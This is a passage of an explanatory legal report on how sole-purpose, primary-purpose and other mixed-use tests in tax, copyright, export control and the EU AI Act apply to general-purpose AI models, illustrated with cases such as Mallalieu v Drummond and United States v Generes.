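# Purpose-based legal tests and general-purpose AI: how the law treats systems with mixed uses

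## What a purpose test is, and why general-purpose models strain it

Many laws use a purpose test, a rule whose outcome depends on what someone makes, holds or uses a thing for. For example, a tax inspector lets the owner of a laptop deduct its cost if they bought it for work. An export official may stop a shipment of ordinary pumps because the buyer runs a weapons plant.

Rules of this kind work well enough on things with one obvious use, but a chatbot has many. The same program can draft an email to a landlord, rank job applicants and answer a question about organic chemistry, perhaps all for one subscriber. If a statute restricts software "for" selecting employees, someone has to decide what the chatbot is for before applying the statute to it.

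Lawyers faced this difficulty long before AI. They regularly deal with mixed use, where one item or act serves both a purpose the law favours or permits and one it does not. Most products have a little mixed use, but a chatbot's use is almost entirely mixed.

### The five parts of a purpose test

An official has to settle five matters to apply a purpose test, even though it reads like a single question. The example of a plumber's van illustrates all five.

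Applying a purpose test means choosing whose purpose counts, and there are usually several candidates. A manufacturer may build a van to haul loads, a dealer may sell it as roomy family transport, and a plumber may buy it to carry pipes. The choice can produce odd results. Andrew Verstein's *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives* (2018), a survey of how US courts treat people who act for several reasons at once, gives the example of a gift. Whether the recipient owes income tax on it can depend on the giver's reasons, even if the giver has since died.

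A purpose test must also specify when to judge purpose. If the plumber retires and fits the van with bunks, it is still a work vehicle under a test based on its purpose at the time of sale, but a camper under one based on present use.

Purpose also has to be proved. The plumber can testify about what he intended, but the pipe racks bolted to the floor, the dealer's brochure and the mileage log are also evidence, and they may support different conclusions. If a rule admits only the brochure, a court can reach the opposite result from the one it would have reached using the log.

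Suppose the log shows that the van carried pipes from Monday to Friday and tents at the weekend. The official then needs a rule for classifying this mixed use, and a second rule for how much the plumber can deduct as a result, which might be all of the van's running costs, none of them, or five-sevenths.

### Rules for mixtures

Several rules for handling mixed purposes recur across the law. A sole-purpose test is the strictest, since it is met only when there is no purpose other than the named one. A single camping trip means that a work van is no longer used "solely" for work. Under a primary-purpose test, officials treat the whole item or act according to its most important purpose, so a van that carries pipes five days a week and tents the other two counts entirely as a work vehicle. Under an any-purpose taint rule, one forbidden purpose decides the treatment of the whole, so the police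 may seize a van used to haul stolen copper for one night, even if it was used lawfully the rest of the year.

Under a foreseeable-use test, officials ask which uses or outcomes someone could reasonably have expected, regardless of what anyone intended. A van dealer may fail the test if a customer asks how much stripped cable the van will hold, even if the dealer does not want anyone to steal cable.

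The law has two other ways to handle mixed use, and neither requires ranking purposes. Under a substantial-lawful-use rule, one real lawful use protects the supplier of the whole product, which is why van makers are not liable for burglaries committed with their vans. Apportionment divides a mixed use into parts and treats each part according to its own purpose, as with the plumber's five-sevenths.

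Verstein shows that these rules cannot all be ranked from lenient to harsh. He calculates that courts could define more than a thousand distinct standards for mixed motives, and finds that they commonly use four: sole, primary, any, and a "but-for" standard, under which the defendant is not liable if the lawful reason alone would have led to the same act. He gives the lawful reason a strength A and the unlawful reason a strength B, and sets 1 as the level above which a reason is enough by itself to make a person act. Strengths add, so a person acts when A + B exceeds 1. A defendant who acted for both reasons is never liable under the sole standard and always liable under the any standard. The defendant is liable under the primary standard if B is greater than A, and under the but-for standard if A is less than 1.

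Two hypothetical employers each dismiss a worker, partly for lateness (A) and partly for an unlawful reason (B). The strengths of these reasons are invented for illustration.

| | A | B | Sole | Primary | But-for | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 0.9 | 0.3 | not liable | not liable | liable | liable |
| Second employer | 1.2 | 1.5 | not liable | liable | not liable | liable |

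The primary and but-for standards give opposite answers in both rows, so neither is stricter than the other. A legislator who wants a "middle" rule therefore has to specify which of these standards applies.

Verstein was writing about people's reasons. Products have no reasons of their own, so a purpose test for a product has to use the purpose of its maker, seller or user. Choosing among them therefore matters much more for products than for acts. The but-for standard would excuse almost every maker of a general-purpose product, because the maker would nearly always have built it even without criminal customers.

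### Why the direction of a rule matters

A "sole purpose" test is strict when it limits a benefit but lenient when it defines an offence. If a town exempted from property tax any hall used solely for worship, one evening of paid concerts would end the exemption. But if a statute made it an offence to sell a device whose sole purpose is to strip copy protection, the seller would not be guilty if the device had even one legitimate use.

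EU copyright law has two such tests, according to Out-Law News, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. For computer programs, copyright owners can pursue sellers of tools whose sole purpose is circumventing protection. A separate directive also covers devices "primarily designed" for circumvention, though its drafters added that it should not prohibit devices with another commercially significant purpose. The second rule could therefore cover a tool that people use mostly for copying and occasionally for something legitimate, while the first would not.

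Verstein calls the sole-motive standard "highly deferential to defendants", and it is in the cases he has in mind. The US Constitution forbids Congress to punish people retroactively, yet courts will uphold a law that ends convicts' social security benefits if it has even a small budgetary reason as well as a punitive one. When the standard instead determines who qualifies for a benefit, it works as any-purpose taint, because if only pure worship earns the exemption, any other purpose loses it. A sole-purpose offence is similar to a substantial-lawful-use rule, except that a trivial lawful use does not satisfy the latter.

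The burden of proof can widen the gap. A prosecutor who must show that a device has no other purpose has to prove a negative. A taxpayer who must show that a hall has no other purpose faces the same difficulty, which in that case helps the government.

### Foundation models, providers and deployers

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for an AI model that is trained on broad data and can then be adapted to many tasks. The training method makes this adaptability possible. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers hide words in ordinary text and train the model to fill in the blanks. To do that for arbitrary sentences, the model has to build an internal representation of language, which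 it can then use for translating, summarising, writing code or sorting applications. The developer never has to specify any of those tasks.

Older AI products had a clear purpose. Workday, for example, sells AI software for screening job applicants. The software's developers had a task, data describing the task, and customers who wanted it done.

A foundation model is also distinct from the products people build on it. The model is a large set of numerical weights. A chatbot adds an interface, standing instructions, filters and terms of service, and a company can build a tutoring service or a hiring tool on the same weights. The EU's AI Act, the main statute written with such models in mind, has separate terms for models and products. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and a general-purpose AI system is a product built on such a model that can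 itself serve many purposes.

The Act also distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and places it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it under their own authority. If a supermarket buys a chatbot and uses it to rank job applicants, the chatbot company is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer. A deployer who changes a system's purpose may take on a provider's duties.

### Why each part becomes harder

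The first difficulty is deciding whose purpose counts. With a single-task system, the developer and customer often work together, and both know the final use. Wang and colleagues point out that the builders of a foundation model may not know how later developers will fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) or why. A provider asked for the model's purpose can truthfully answer "nothing in particular" or "almost anything", but neither answer helps a court much. Wang and colleagues also argue that the features shared by such a model's applications tend to be technical, such as the model's size and the amount of computation behind it. Those features are easy to measure, but little can be learned from them about any particular harm.

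The timing problem is worse when users choose the purpose late, one conversation at a time. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which analyses conversations with the company's Claude models, puts the personal share of chat and office-assistant use at around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. The provider can also shift how people use a product that millions already have. After OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator in April 2026, messages about images and other media rose to 7.8% of the total, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). That count covers accounts that individuals mostly manage themselves, so it leaves out much corporate use.

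A general-purpose model lacks design features like those that showed the purpose of the plumber's van, because the same weights produce every kind of output. The output doesn't prove the purpose either. Anthropic found that 44% of the plans and strategies its models wrote were for work and 49% were personal; for translations the figures were 42% and 44%. Some outputs are stronger evidence of purpose (82% of database queries were for work), but an email, a summary or a ranked list of names could belong to almost any project.

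Unlike a van maker, however, a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has something like a log of every use. Anthropic's figures come from such records. But its software infers purpose from the conversation, and a user with a bad purpose has reason not to mention it. A company that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download gets no log of what people do with them. Under the AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" depends instead on the provider's own instructions, marketing, statements and technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

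Deciding which of several purposes is primary is harder still, because it requires a stable ranking. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, suggests there may not be one. In Brazil, work and non-work use were almost even in early 2023, but non-work use later rose to about 80%. Personal use alone ranged from 55.0% of conversations in Nigeria to 63.7% in Brazil. These figures don't represent the whole world, since the Indian sample, at least, was young and full of students, but they show that the "primary purpose" of ChatGPT depends on where and when someone measures its use.

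Counting uses may be the wrong method anyway. Drafting emails accounts for 7% of Claude's work conversations. Questions that would help someone make a chemical weapon are presumably a minute fraction of the total, but they worry governments far more. The purity rules don't require counting, but they produce the same result for every foundation model, since none has a sole purpose and nearly all have some forbidden use.

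Foreseeability looks more promising, though Wang and colleagues are doubtful. They argue that many final uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible for its developer to foresee, and that courts have been reluctant to hold the makers of such tools liable. A telephone company, for example, is not sued over a crime planned by phone. They do not conclude that developers should escape responsibility, because developers keep control over the systems they release. Some uses are also easy to foresee. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen mainstream language models as résumé screeners, with 24,024 paired postings for each, and a provider could hardly call that use unexpected now. A model's behavior in that use is harder to predict, as the audit found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between older and newer models.

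An all-or-nothing rule would either restrict a model's help with emails along with its help with weapons chemistry, or leave both unrestricted. Apportionment would be fairer, but it requires parts that someone can separate. An accountant can divide a van's mileage between uses, but no one can identify the portion of a model's weights used for hiring. Wang and colleagues add that once another company has fine-tuned a model or built it into a product, no one can cleanly take the result apart to see who is responsible for what.

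### Why compare these four fields

Courts seldom look to other fields of law when they deal with mixed purposes. Verstein describes a 1972 tax case in which Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the US Supreme Court, rejected tort law's idea of causation as a guide to mixed motives. In a 1989 employment case, every Justice relied on that idea, and neither Blackmun nor the colleagues who had joined him in 1972 mentioned the earlier opinion.

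Tax law, export control, copyright and the oversight of dual-use research (research whose results could serve both good and harmful ends) have long dealt with mixed purposes in different ways. American tax courts mostly rank the purposes, while tax authorities sometimes divide the expense between them. Export officials can restrict a whole item because of one feared use. In US copyright law, a substantial lawful use can protect the supplier. Reviewers of dual-use research consider the results someone could reasonably expect, regardless of what the scientist intended.

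The fields also place the burden on different people at different times. A taxpayer uses receipts to account for her own use after the year ends, while an exporter has to judge a stranger's future use before shipping the goods. A deployer that uses a model to rank job applicants is in roughly the taxpayer's position. The model's provider is much closer to the exporter's position, but has to judge how millions of strangers will use the model.

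## Sole-purpose tests: when any second purpose loses the benefit

A self-employed person in the UK can deduct an expense from her taxable profits only if she incurred it "wholly and exclusively" for her trade. Under this sole-purpose test, she loses the deduction if she had any other purpose, however minor. The Court of Appeal refused a company's deduction for payments to a rugby club and confirmed that the business purpose must be the only one, according to *Interfish Ltd v Revenue and Customs Commissioners*, a report in the barristers' magazine Counsel. "Exclusively" has a looser meaning in US charity law, which allows a minor second purpose.

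### A barrister's court clothes

The best-known example is the House of Lords' decision in *Mallalieu v Drummond* (1983). Ann Mallalieu was a barrister. The Bar Council's notes on court dress called for dark suits or dresses, mostly white blouses and black shoes. She bought clothes to match and wore them only for work. In the 1977/78 tax year she claimed a deduction of about £500 for replacing, laundering and cleaning them.

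Mallalieu had plenty of other clothes at home, and she bought the dark ones only because she could not have appeared in court without them. She did not think about warmth or decency when she bought them. The General Commissioners, who heard the case first, accepted all this. They still found that she had two purposes, to earn profits and to be properly clothed while she earned them, and refused the deduction. The High Court and the Court of Appeal sided with Mallalieu, but the House of Lords restored the refusal by four votes to one.

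Lord Brightman gave the majority's reasons. Mallalieu would lose if she spent the money to serve anything besides her practice, even if the practice was her main purpose. The Commissioners had to establish her object when she spent the money, and later events counted only as evidence of her state of mind at that time. No one doubted that she had been thinking only of her practice, but Brightman held that a person's object can include more than her conscious motive. Like anyone, Mallalieu needed clothes to wear on the way to work and while there, and he thought it "inescapable" that meeting this need was one of her objects.

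Brightman was also worried about the claims that would follow if Mallalieu won. Her counsel accepted that the argument would let every self-employed person deduct the upkeep of a complete working wardrobe, including underwear, partly at other taxpayers' expense. Mallalieu's dislike of dark clothes did not help her case, because Brightman thought it would be absurd for the law to treat a blonde barrister with no dark dresses differently from a brunette who owned plenty.

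Lord Elwyn-Jones dissented. He considered the test subjective, and the Commissioners had believed Mallalieu's account of what she had in mind. He thought any warmth she got from clothing she was required to wear was incidental. If purpose means what someone has in mind, his argument was stronger, because the majority in effect inferred a purpose from the kind of thing she bought.

HMRC, the UK tax authority, has since turned that inference into a rule about the item bought. Under *BIM37910*, a page of HMRC's manual for inspectors, the only question is whether the clothing might suit a hypothetical person's everyday wardrobe. A nurse's uniform and a waiter's tailcoat still qualify for a deduction. Inspectors do not have to establish a private purpose for everyday clothing and similar spending, according to *BIM37900*. For most other expenses, they have to establish the payer's purposes case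 by case, according to *BIM37100*. A trader can sometimes deduct an identifiable business part of a mixed expense, but the official notes on *Section 34* of the current statute give Mallalieu's clothes as an example of an expense with no such part.

### A second purpose or a side effect

Brightman accepted that a business expense could be deductible even if the taxpayer enjoyed it. His example was a medical consultant who flies to the south of France to treat a patient, who is also a friend, and stays a week in the friend's house. The consultant can deduct the air fare if he went only to treat the patient, because the holiday is then an effect of the journey and not a reason for it. He can't deduct the fare if the week on the Riviera was even a small part of his reason for going.

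Both trips would look the same on a bank statement. Only the consultant's reasons differ, and he is the main witness to them. A sole-purpose test is easy to apply once the purposes are known, but it doesn't help establish what they were.

The distinction matters for general-purpose software. Suppose a freelance translator subscribes to a chatbot and uses it only for translation. The chatbot could also plan her holidays, but an unused ability is neither a purpose nor an effect. Mallalieu's clothes kept her warm whenever she wore them, whereas the translator gets no private benefit from her subscription. On Brightman's reasoning, the translator should get her deduction. An inspector who adapted HMRC's wardrobe question to ask whether a chatbot might suit someone's everyday life would refuse it. That question would be a poor test to use beyond clothes because it would disqualify every general-purpose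 product.

### A room used only for work

US tax law avoids some of the trouble over motives by looking at use. Under section 280A of the Internal Revenue Code, a self-employed person can generally deduct home-office costs only for a portion of the home that is "exclusively used on a regular basis" for business, for example as the principal place of business or as somewhere to meet clients. The Internal Revenue Service gives the example of a lawyer who writes briefs in a den where the family also relaxes. He gets no deduction for the den, however much he works there. Congress made exceptions to the exclusive-use rule for storing stock and for day-care businesses.

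Because the rule applies to a "portion" of the home, a taxpayer can comply by setting aside a spare room, even though hardly any home would pass as a whole. A strict test is much easier to meet if people can set aside a small enough unit and keep everything else out of it, as the lawyer can by sending his family to another room. An AI company can't divide a model's weights that way, although it can reserve a whole copy of the model for one customer.

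### Copying for research

Copyright law also has sole-purpose tests, which bear directly on AI because developers copy works to train models. Under section 29A of the UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, a person with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis "for the sole purpose of research for a non-commercial purpose". A university that subscribes to a journal can therefore copy every article and analyse the collection with software for such research, and the publisher can't prevent this by contract. But if the university passes the copies to someone else or uses them for any other purpose without the owner's permission, it infringes copyright.

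The law firm Bristows argues in *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (2023) that the research must be non-commercial, whatever body carries it out. A company could qualify in theory, though it rarely would in practice. According to the government's guidance, the Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014), a university researcher doing contract research for a company probably falls outside the exception. A researcher in a department that a company partly funds is probably covered if she chooses her own topics, can publish freely and has a non-commercial purpose.

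The EU's exception for temporary copies depends partly on the purpose of the copy itself. Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive, a 2001 copyright directive, covers copies that are transient or incidental, form an integral and essential part of a technological process, and have no independent economic significance. Their sole purpose must be to enable a transmission in a network or a lawful use of the work. A typical example is the copy of a web page that a browser holds while someone reads it. In *Infopaq* (2009), a firm scanned newspapers for keywords and printed each keyword with the five words on either side. The EU's Court of Justice held that the printout was not transient because it lasted until someone chose to throw it away.

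The UK has kept this exception in its own law, and some developers have cited it for AI training, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The exception fits training datasets poorly because developers usually store, clean and reuse them, and a good dataset is valuable in itself. The British Copyright Council told the government that the exception is no replacement for licences when companies crawl the web and store what they find. A copy that exists only for an instant during a training run is more likely to qualify, but it still has to serve a lawful use.

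### When a company sells the university's model

Suppose a university trains a language model on journal articles under section 29A, and a company later sells the model. Whether the university infringed copyright depends mainly on what it intended when it copied the articles. The Intellectual Property Office places no restriction on commercialising the results of an analysis if the original purpose was solely non-commercial. A university that intended only non-commercial research can therefore license its model to a company two years later. In Brightman's terms, the sale is an effect of the research rather than its object. If the grant application had promised a spin-out company, the university would have had a second purpose from the start, and the copying would very likely have infringed.

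Bristows calls this a grey area. The firm expects a judge to want fairly compelling evidence of the original purpose, but says it is "anyone's guess" how to provide it. A publisher might also cite *Mallalieu* to argue that a university which routinely sells its models has a commercial object, whatever its researchers had in mind. Courts do not have to accept that argument, because the Lords were interpreting a tax statute rather than a copyright statute.

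A second problem is that the model may contain copies of the articles. The university can't give the company its collection, so it may also infringe by handing over weights from which someone could recover the articles. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court held that a model could in principle be an infringing copy, but saw no evidence that the image generator Stable Diffusion contained any of the works at issue. A Munich court, by contrast, treated song lyrics in an OpenAI model's output as evidence that the model had memorised them. Getty has since appealed to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

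Universities have reason to avoid mining that might count as commercial. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* warns researchers that the exception does not cover mining for profit, whether direct or indirect. That is stricter than necessary if the only profit comes later and is unplanned. In Research Consulting's *Text and data mining in HE and public research*, the researcher Petr Knoth complains that uncertainty about what counts as commercial hurts universities most, because companies will go ahead anyway while universities "are not allowed to take risks".

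The journal publisher RELX wants official guidance to make clear that anyone who trains a model under the exception must get licences for the works before commercialising the model, while the Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance wants a broader research purpose that reflects partnerships between public bodies and companies.

The UK government has so far left section 29A unchanged. In March 2026 it dropped its earlier preference for a broad data-mining exception with an opt-out for copyright owners, and said it would gather more evidence before changing the law. By October, when a committee chair wrote to the minister (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026), the government had still not said what regulatory action it would take. One option it is considering is a new exception focused on science and research. It expects that developers could not rely on this exception to train general-purpose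 models, so they would still need licences for training in the UK.

### Exemptions from the AI Act

The AI Act uses sole-purpose tests to exempt some systems entirely. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Both ministries and private contractors can rely on this exemption.

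Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, covers mixed use. For example, a system that picks out people and vehicles in drone footage falls outside the Act if the provider sells it only to armies for military use. If the provider also sells it to police forces, the system has both an excluded and a non-excluded purpose, so it falls within the Act and the provider has to comply.

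Recital 24 also covers systems that change hands or change use:

| Situation | Does the Act apply? | Who has to comply? |
|---|---|---|
| A provider sells a system only to armies, for military use | No | No one |
| A provider sells the same system to armies and police forces | Yes, though not to the armies' military use | The provider |
| An army lends its system to a flood-relief agency | Yes, for the relief work | The agency, unless the system already complies |
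| An army buys a civilian system for military use | Not to the military use | The provider, for its civilian product |

A single police customer is therefore enough to bring the provider under the Act, and a company that offers a chatbot to the public keeps its duties even if it also sells the chatbot to a defence ministry. The company might be able to build a separate system for the ministry from the same model, though the public chatbot would still have to comply. Article 2(3) applies to systems, so one sold only for defence could qualify for the exclusion.

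Article 2(6) excludes from the Act AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and ...". Both the development and the use have to meet the test. A model that a laboratory builds and uses only for its own protein experiments would pass. A commercial chatbot does not pass just because a chemist uses it in her research, and recital 25 confirms that such systems remain subject to the Act. Article 2(8) also exempts research and testing that developers do before release, except for testing in real-world conditions.

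Under copyright law, the outcome depends on why the university copied the articles, so an unplanned sale of its language model years later does not make the copying unlawful. But the sale ends the model's exemption under the AI Act, because once a company puts the model on the market for general use, it is no longer in service solely for research.

### The case for a strict rule

Under a sole-purpose test, officials don't have to rank purposes or measure their shares. The test is also hard to abuse, because a taxpayer can't make a private expense deductible by adding a business reason. But it is less clear than it looks. In *Mallalieu*, the judges agreed that a second purpose would rule out the deduction, and they had the same findings about what the barrister was thinking, but they disagreed about whether she had a second purpose.

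The test also does little to distinguish between foundation models, because almost all of them fail it. A university that hopes for a small licence fee fails, as does a company training a product for a billion people. *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission by Creative Commons, the organisation behind widely used open licences, calls for an EU research exception with no commercial restriction, so that public bodies can partner with companies.

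A sole-purpose test is easier to defend when the exemption removes safeguards. If "mainly military" were enough under the AI Act, the provider of the drone system could sell to nine armies and one police force, and the people the police watched would lose the Act's protection, even though the military sales do nothing to reduce the risk to them. The provider loses little by failing the test, since it only has to follow the same rules as other civilian suppliers.

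This defence is weaker for research copying. The safeguard is the copyright owner's right to refuse or to charge, which matters to people who live by their writing. But a research team that fails the test may be unable to afford the licences it needs for thousands of works. A minor commercial aim could stop a project that mostly benefits the public, even if a sale would have done the authors little harm.

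## Primary-purpose tests: ranking the purposes, and what happens when none ranks first

Under a primary-purpose test, officials rank the purposes a thing serves and treat the whole thing according to the one that comes first. Minor purposes don't change the result. Under such a test, a university that copied articles mainly for research could hope for a small licence fee without losing its exception, and Ann Mallalieu could probably have deducted her court clothes. Likewise, an item whose main purpose is forbidden is treated as forbidden even if its minor purposes are respectable.

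Ranking purposes requires a common scale, and lawmakers have used at least three: how strongly each reason motivated a person, how much of each use took place, and what engineers built the thing to do. These scales can give different results for the same laptop if its owner bought it mainly for work but uses it mainly for films, and its maker designed it for neither in particular.

### Ranking motives

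The U.S. Supreme Court's *Malat v. Riddell* (1966) settled the meaning of "primarily" in a tax rule that denies capital-gains treatment to property held "primarily for sale to customers" in the ordinary course of business. Malat belonged to a joint venture that bought a 45-acre site. He said the partners had meant to build and run apartments, while the government said they had meant to rent or sell, whichever was more profitable. The partners struggled to find financing, sold the interior lots and ran into zoning restrictions. Malat then sold his interest in the rest and wanted to report his profit on that sale as a capital gain.

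The government argued that a purpose could be "primary" if it was substantial. The Court disagreed and read the word in its everyday sense, as "of first importance" or "principally". It sent the case back for new findings. The trial judge had found that the partners intended to sell or to rent, depending on which looked more profitable, and it is hard to say which of those purposes ranks first. Many AI companies similarly release a model and then develop whichever uses customers will pay for.

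Six years later, in *United States v. Generes* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court had to rank Allen Generes's two motives for signing an indemnity agreement. Generes was the part-time president of a construction company that he ran with his son-in-law. He owned 44% of the shares, for which he had paid $38,900, and drew a salary of $12,000 for six to eight hours' work a week. He had agreed to indemnify the insurer that guaranteed the company's contracts. In 1962 the company defaulted on two projects, and he had to pay the insurer about $162,000.

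Generes could deduct the loss from his ordinary income if he had signed to protect his job, but could claim only a restricted capital loss if he had signed to protect his investment. More than $40,000 in tax depended on the classification, and he could not split the debt between the two categories under the tax code. The trial judge told the jury that protecting his job had to be a significant motive but not necessarily the primary one, and Generes won.

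The Supreme Court reversed the verdict and required a dominant motive. Justice Blackmun reasoned that an employee who owns part of the company always has both motives, so a jury asked whether the job motive was significant would always say yes. Jurors can decide which motive was dominant by comparing the risk the person took with the reward.

The Court then made that comparison itself. Generes had testified that he was thinking only of his job, not his investment. His salary was about $7,000 after federal tax. He also had to protect his $38,900 investment, his loans to the company and his son-in-law's livelihood. The majority concluded that no reasonable jury could find that protecting his salary was his main motive. Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that the company could not get work without the guarantees, and that Generes would have lost his job without that work.

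In practice, the test of motive had become a comparison of sums of money. That makes it easier to apply to a company, because a court can look at the company's accounts and doesn't have to identify a state of mind, which a company lacks. A court could compare what a chatbot provider stood to earn from each kind of use, and would almost certainly find that it stood to earn the most from lawful uses.

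The government argued for a weak reading of "primarily" in *Malat* and a strict standard in *Generes*, each of which would have raised more tax. Generes complained that the government also relied on merely significant motives when it taxed hoarded company profits and gifts made in expectation of death. Blackmun saw no inconsistency, because Congress had written those provisions to stop tax avoidance. A legislature could take the same approach to AI, granting a privilege only if a system's dominant purpose is good but imposing a restriction if a bad purpose is merely significant.

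### Ranking amounts of use

Officials can measure time spent more easily than they can judge motives. The regulation in the Internal Revenue Service's *Traveling expenses* (2012) allows a taxpayer who combines business with a holiday to deduct the fare only if the trip relates primarily to business. The time spent on each is an important factor, though all the circumstances count. In the regulation's example, a trip with one week of work followed by five weeks of vacation is primarily personal unless there is a clear showing to the contrary.

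Suppose the traveller flew from Boston to San Diego for $600 and paid $150 a night for a hotel. She can't deduct the fare, but she can deduct $1,050 for the hotel during her working week. If she had worked five weeks and taken one off, she could have deducted the whole fare and 35 hotel nights, or $5,850 in all. The rule ranks purposes only for the fare, which is hard to divide, and apportions costs at the destination. Lord Brightman's consultant, who flew to the Riviera to treat a friend, could have kept his deduction under a rule like this if the treatment was his main reason for going.

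Congress once set an exact threshold for home computers. Section 280F of the Internal Revenue Code covers "listed property", things such as cars that people readily use for both work and pleasure. Until the end of 2017, the list included computers, except those kept at a business's own premises. An owner who used a listed computer more than 50% for business could write off the business share quickly, often all in the first year. At 50% or less, the owner had to spread that write-off over several years.

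For a computer that cost $2,000, the difference looked like this:

| Business use | Business share of the cost | Usual deduction in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | $1,020 | up to $1,020 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $100 |

A difference of one percentage point in use therefore reduced the owner's first-year deductions by $920, although she could claim the rest later. The primary-purpose test determined how quickly she could take the deductions that apportionment allowed. She also had to keep tracking her business use, because she had to give back part of the advantage if that use fell to half or less in a later year. Congress took computers that owners began using after 2017 off the list.

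A freelance translator could apply a threshold like this to her own chatbot subscription by checking her chat history. For the provider, the result would depend on how millions of customers used the product. If their habits shifted, a 50% threshold could move the product into a different legal category even though the provider hadn't changed it.

### Ranking by design

An export official usually has to decide before anyone has used the goods, so there are no records of use to consult. US export rules therefore often depend on what a developer designed an item to do. Many entries on the Commerce Control List, the main US list of controlled civilian and dual-use goods, cover items "specially designed" for a controlled function or product. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, defines the phrase in two steps, a "catch" that brings items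 within the definition and a "release" that excludes some of them.

The catch covers an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that the list controls. It also covers any part, accessory or software for use with a listed item. The bureau illustrates the "peculiarly responsible" standard with a garage-door opener. Someone could use one to set off explosives, since it sends an encoded signal to another device, but it is not specially designed for detonation because its range is short and its encoding is simpler than detonation equipment usually requires.

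The release exempts some parts, accessories and software, including ordinary screws and springs and parts equivalent to ones already used in uncontrolled products. It also exempts a part if its developer knew that it would go into both controlled and uncontrolled products. This is more generous than ranking the purposes, because the part is exempt even if its main use was always going to be in the controlled product. The release also covers a "general purpose commodity or software", which the bureau defines as one developed with no knowledge that it was for use with a particular product or type of product.

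To qualify for the release, developers who rely on what they knew or intended must prove it with documents from the time of development, such as concept designs, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. The State Department's rules for military items have a similar general-purpose release with the same documentation requirement, according to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

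Finished products get no general-purpose release. For them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs*, the "peculiarly responsible" standard is the entire definition. How officials classified a foundation model would therefore matter a good deal if a control entry used the phrase "specially designed." If they treated the model as software, its developer could point to records showing that it had no particular product in mind. If they treated it as part of a finished product, the maker would have to show that development had not given the product the special properties the entry describes. Whether it had is a technical question, and the answer could change with each new model.

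A different design test applies to products that contain encryption. The rules mainly cover products whose primary function is information security, communications or networking, or computing, according to *5A002 a.1-a.5*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance on one entry in the control list. The primary function is the "obvious or main purpose", or the function that isn't there to support other functions. A vending machine that sends an encrypted message when it runs out of soda falls outside these categories because the encryption only supports selling drinks.

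In the bureau's other examples, versatility counts against a product. A child's laptop that connects securely to a single literacy site falls outside the main categories, but an ordinary laptop falls within them because its main function is "general purpose computing". A chat app also falls within them, while an app that a car shop uses to message customers about repairs does not. A general chatbot app with controlled encryption would probably count as information processing, while a literacy tutor built on the same model would resemble the child's laptop.

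Products inside the category are not always strictly controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security releases general-purpose computers and servers from control if they use only published or commercial encryption standards and the encryption meets a further condition, such as being integral to an uncontrolled operating system. Officials therefore consider the product's primary function first and then the encryption itself, which is easier to inspect.

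### Three routes to the same ban

A primary-purpose test in copyright law once exempted general-purpose computers from a rule about copying. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required makers of digital audio recorders to build in copy controls and pay royalties, but only if they designed or marketed the recording function for the primary purpose of making private copies of digital music. The record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early portable player that loaded MP3 files from a computer.

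In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, Judge O'Scannlain (1999) held that computers fell outside the Act because their primary purpose was to run programs and store the data those programs needed, even though they could also copy music. The trial judge had warned that any manufacturer could then avoid the Act by passing music through a computer first. O'Scannlain conceded that this might be true but concluded that Congress seemed to have created the "loophole" deliberately. The Rio, which copied only from computers, also fell outside the Act.

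Congress had by then passed a broader rule for tools that break digital locks. Under section 1201(a)(2) of the copyright statute, as set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 121*, no one may make, import or sell a product, service or component if any of these conditions is met:

- Someone designed or produced it primarily to circumvent a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work.
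- It has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from circumvention.
- The seller, or someone acting with the seller, markets it for circumvention, and the seller knows that it is for that use.

Only the design condition is an ordinary primary-purpose test. The other two let a copyright owner win without proving what the engineers had in mind. Three invented products show how the conditions work together:

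| Product | Primarily designed to circumvent? | Few other commercial uses? | Marketed to circumvent? | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program built only to unlock films | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An ordinary video player advertised as a way to unlock films | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A general chatbot that can write unlocking code | No | No | No | No |

The seller of the film-unlocking program can't escape liability by advertising it as a backup tool, because customers have little reason to buy it except to unlock films. The seller of the video player can't rely on the player's many innocent uses, which might have counted for more under *Sony v. Universal*, the 1984 decision that protects suppliers of products with substantial lawful uses. The chatbot passes on all three counts, but its provider would risk liability by promoting it as a way to unlock films.

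Because the ban also covers components, a company can't avoid it by building an unlocking module into a large general-purpose product. Similarly, if a company attached a specialised circumvention tool to an ordinary chatbot, a court could rank the tool's purposes separately from the chatbot's. Section 1201 also provides that makers of consumer electronics and computers need not design their products to respond to any particular copy-protection measure.

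### When no purpose ranks first

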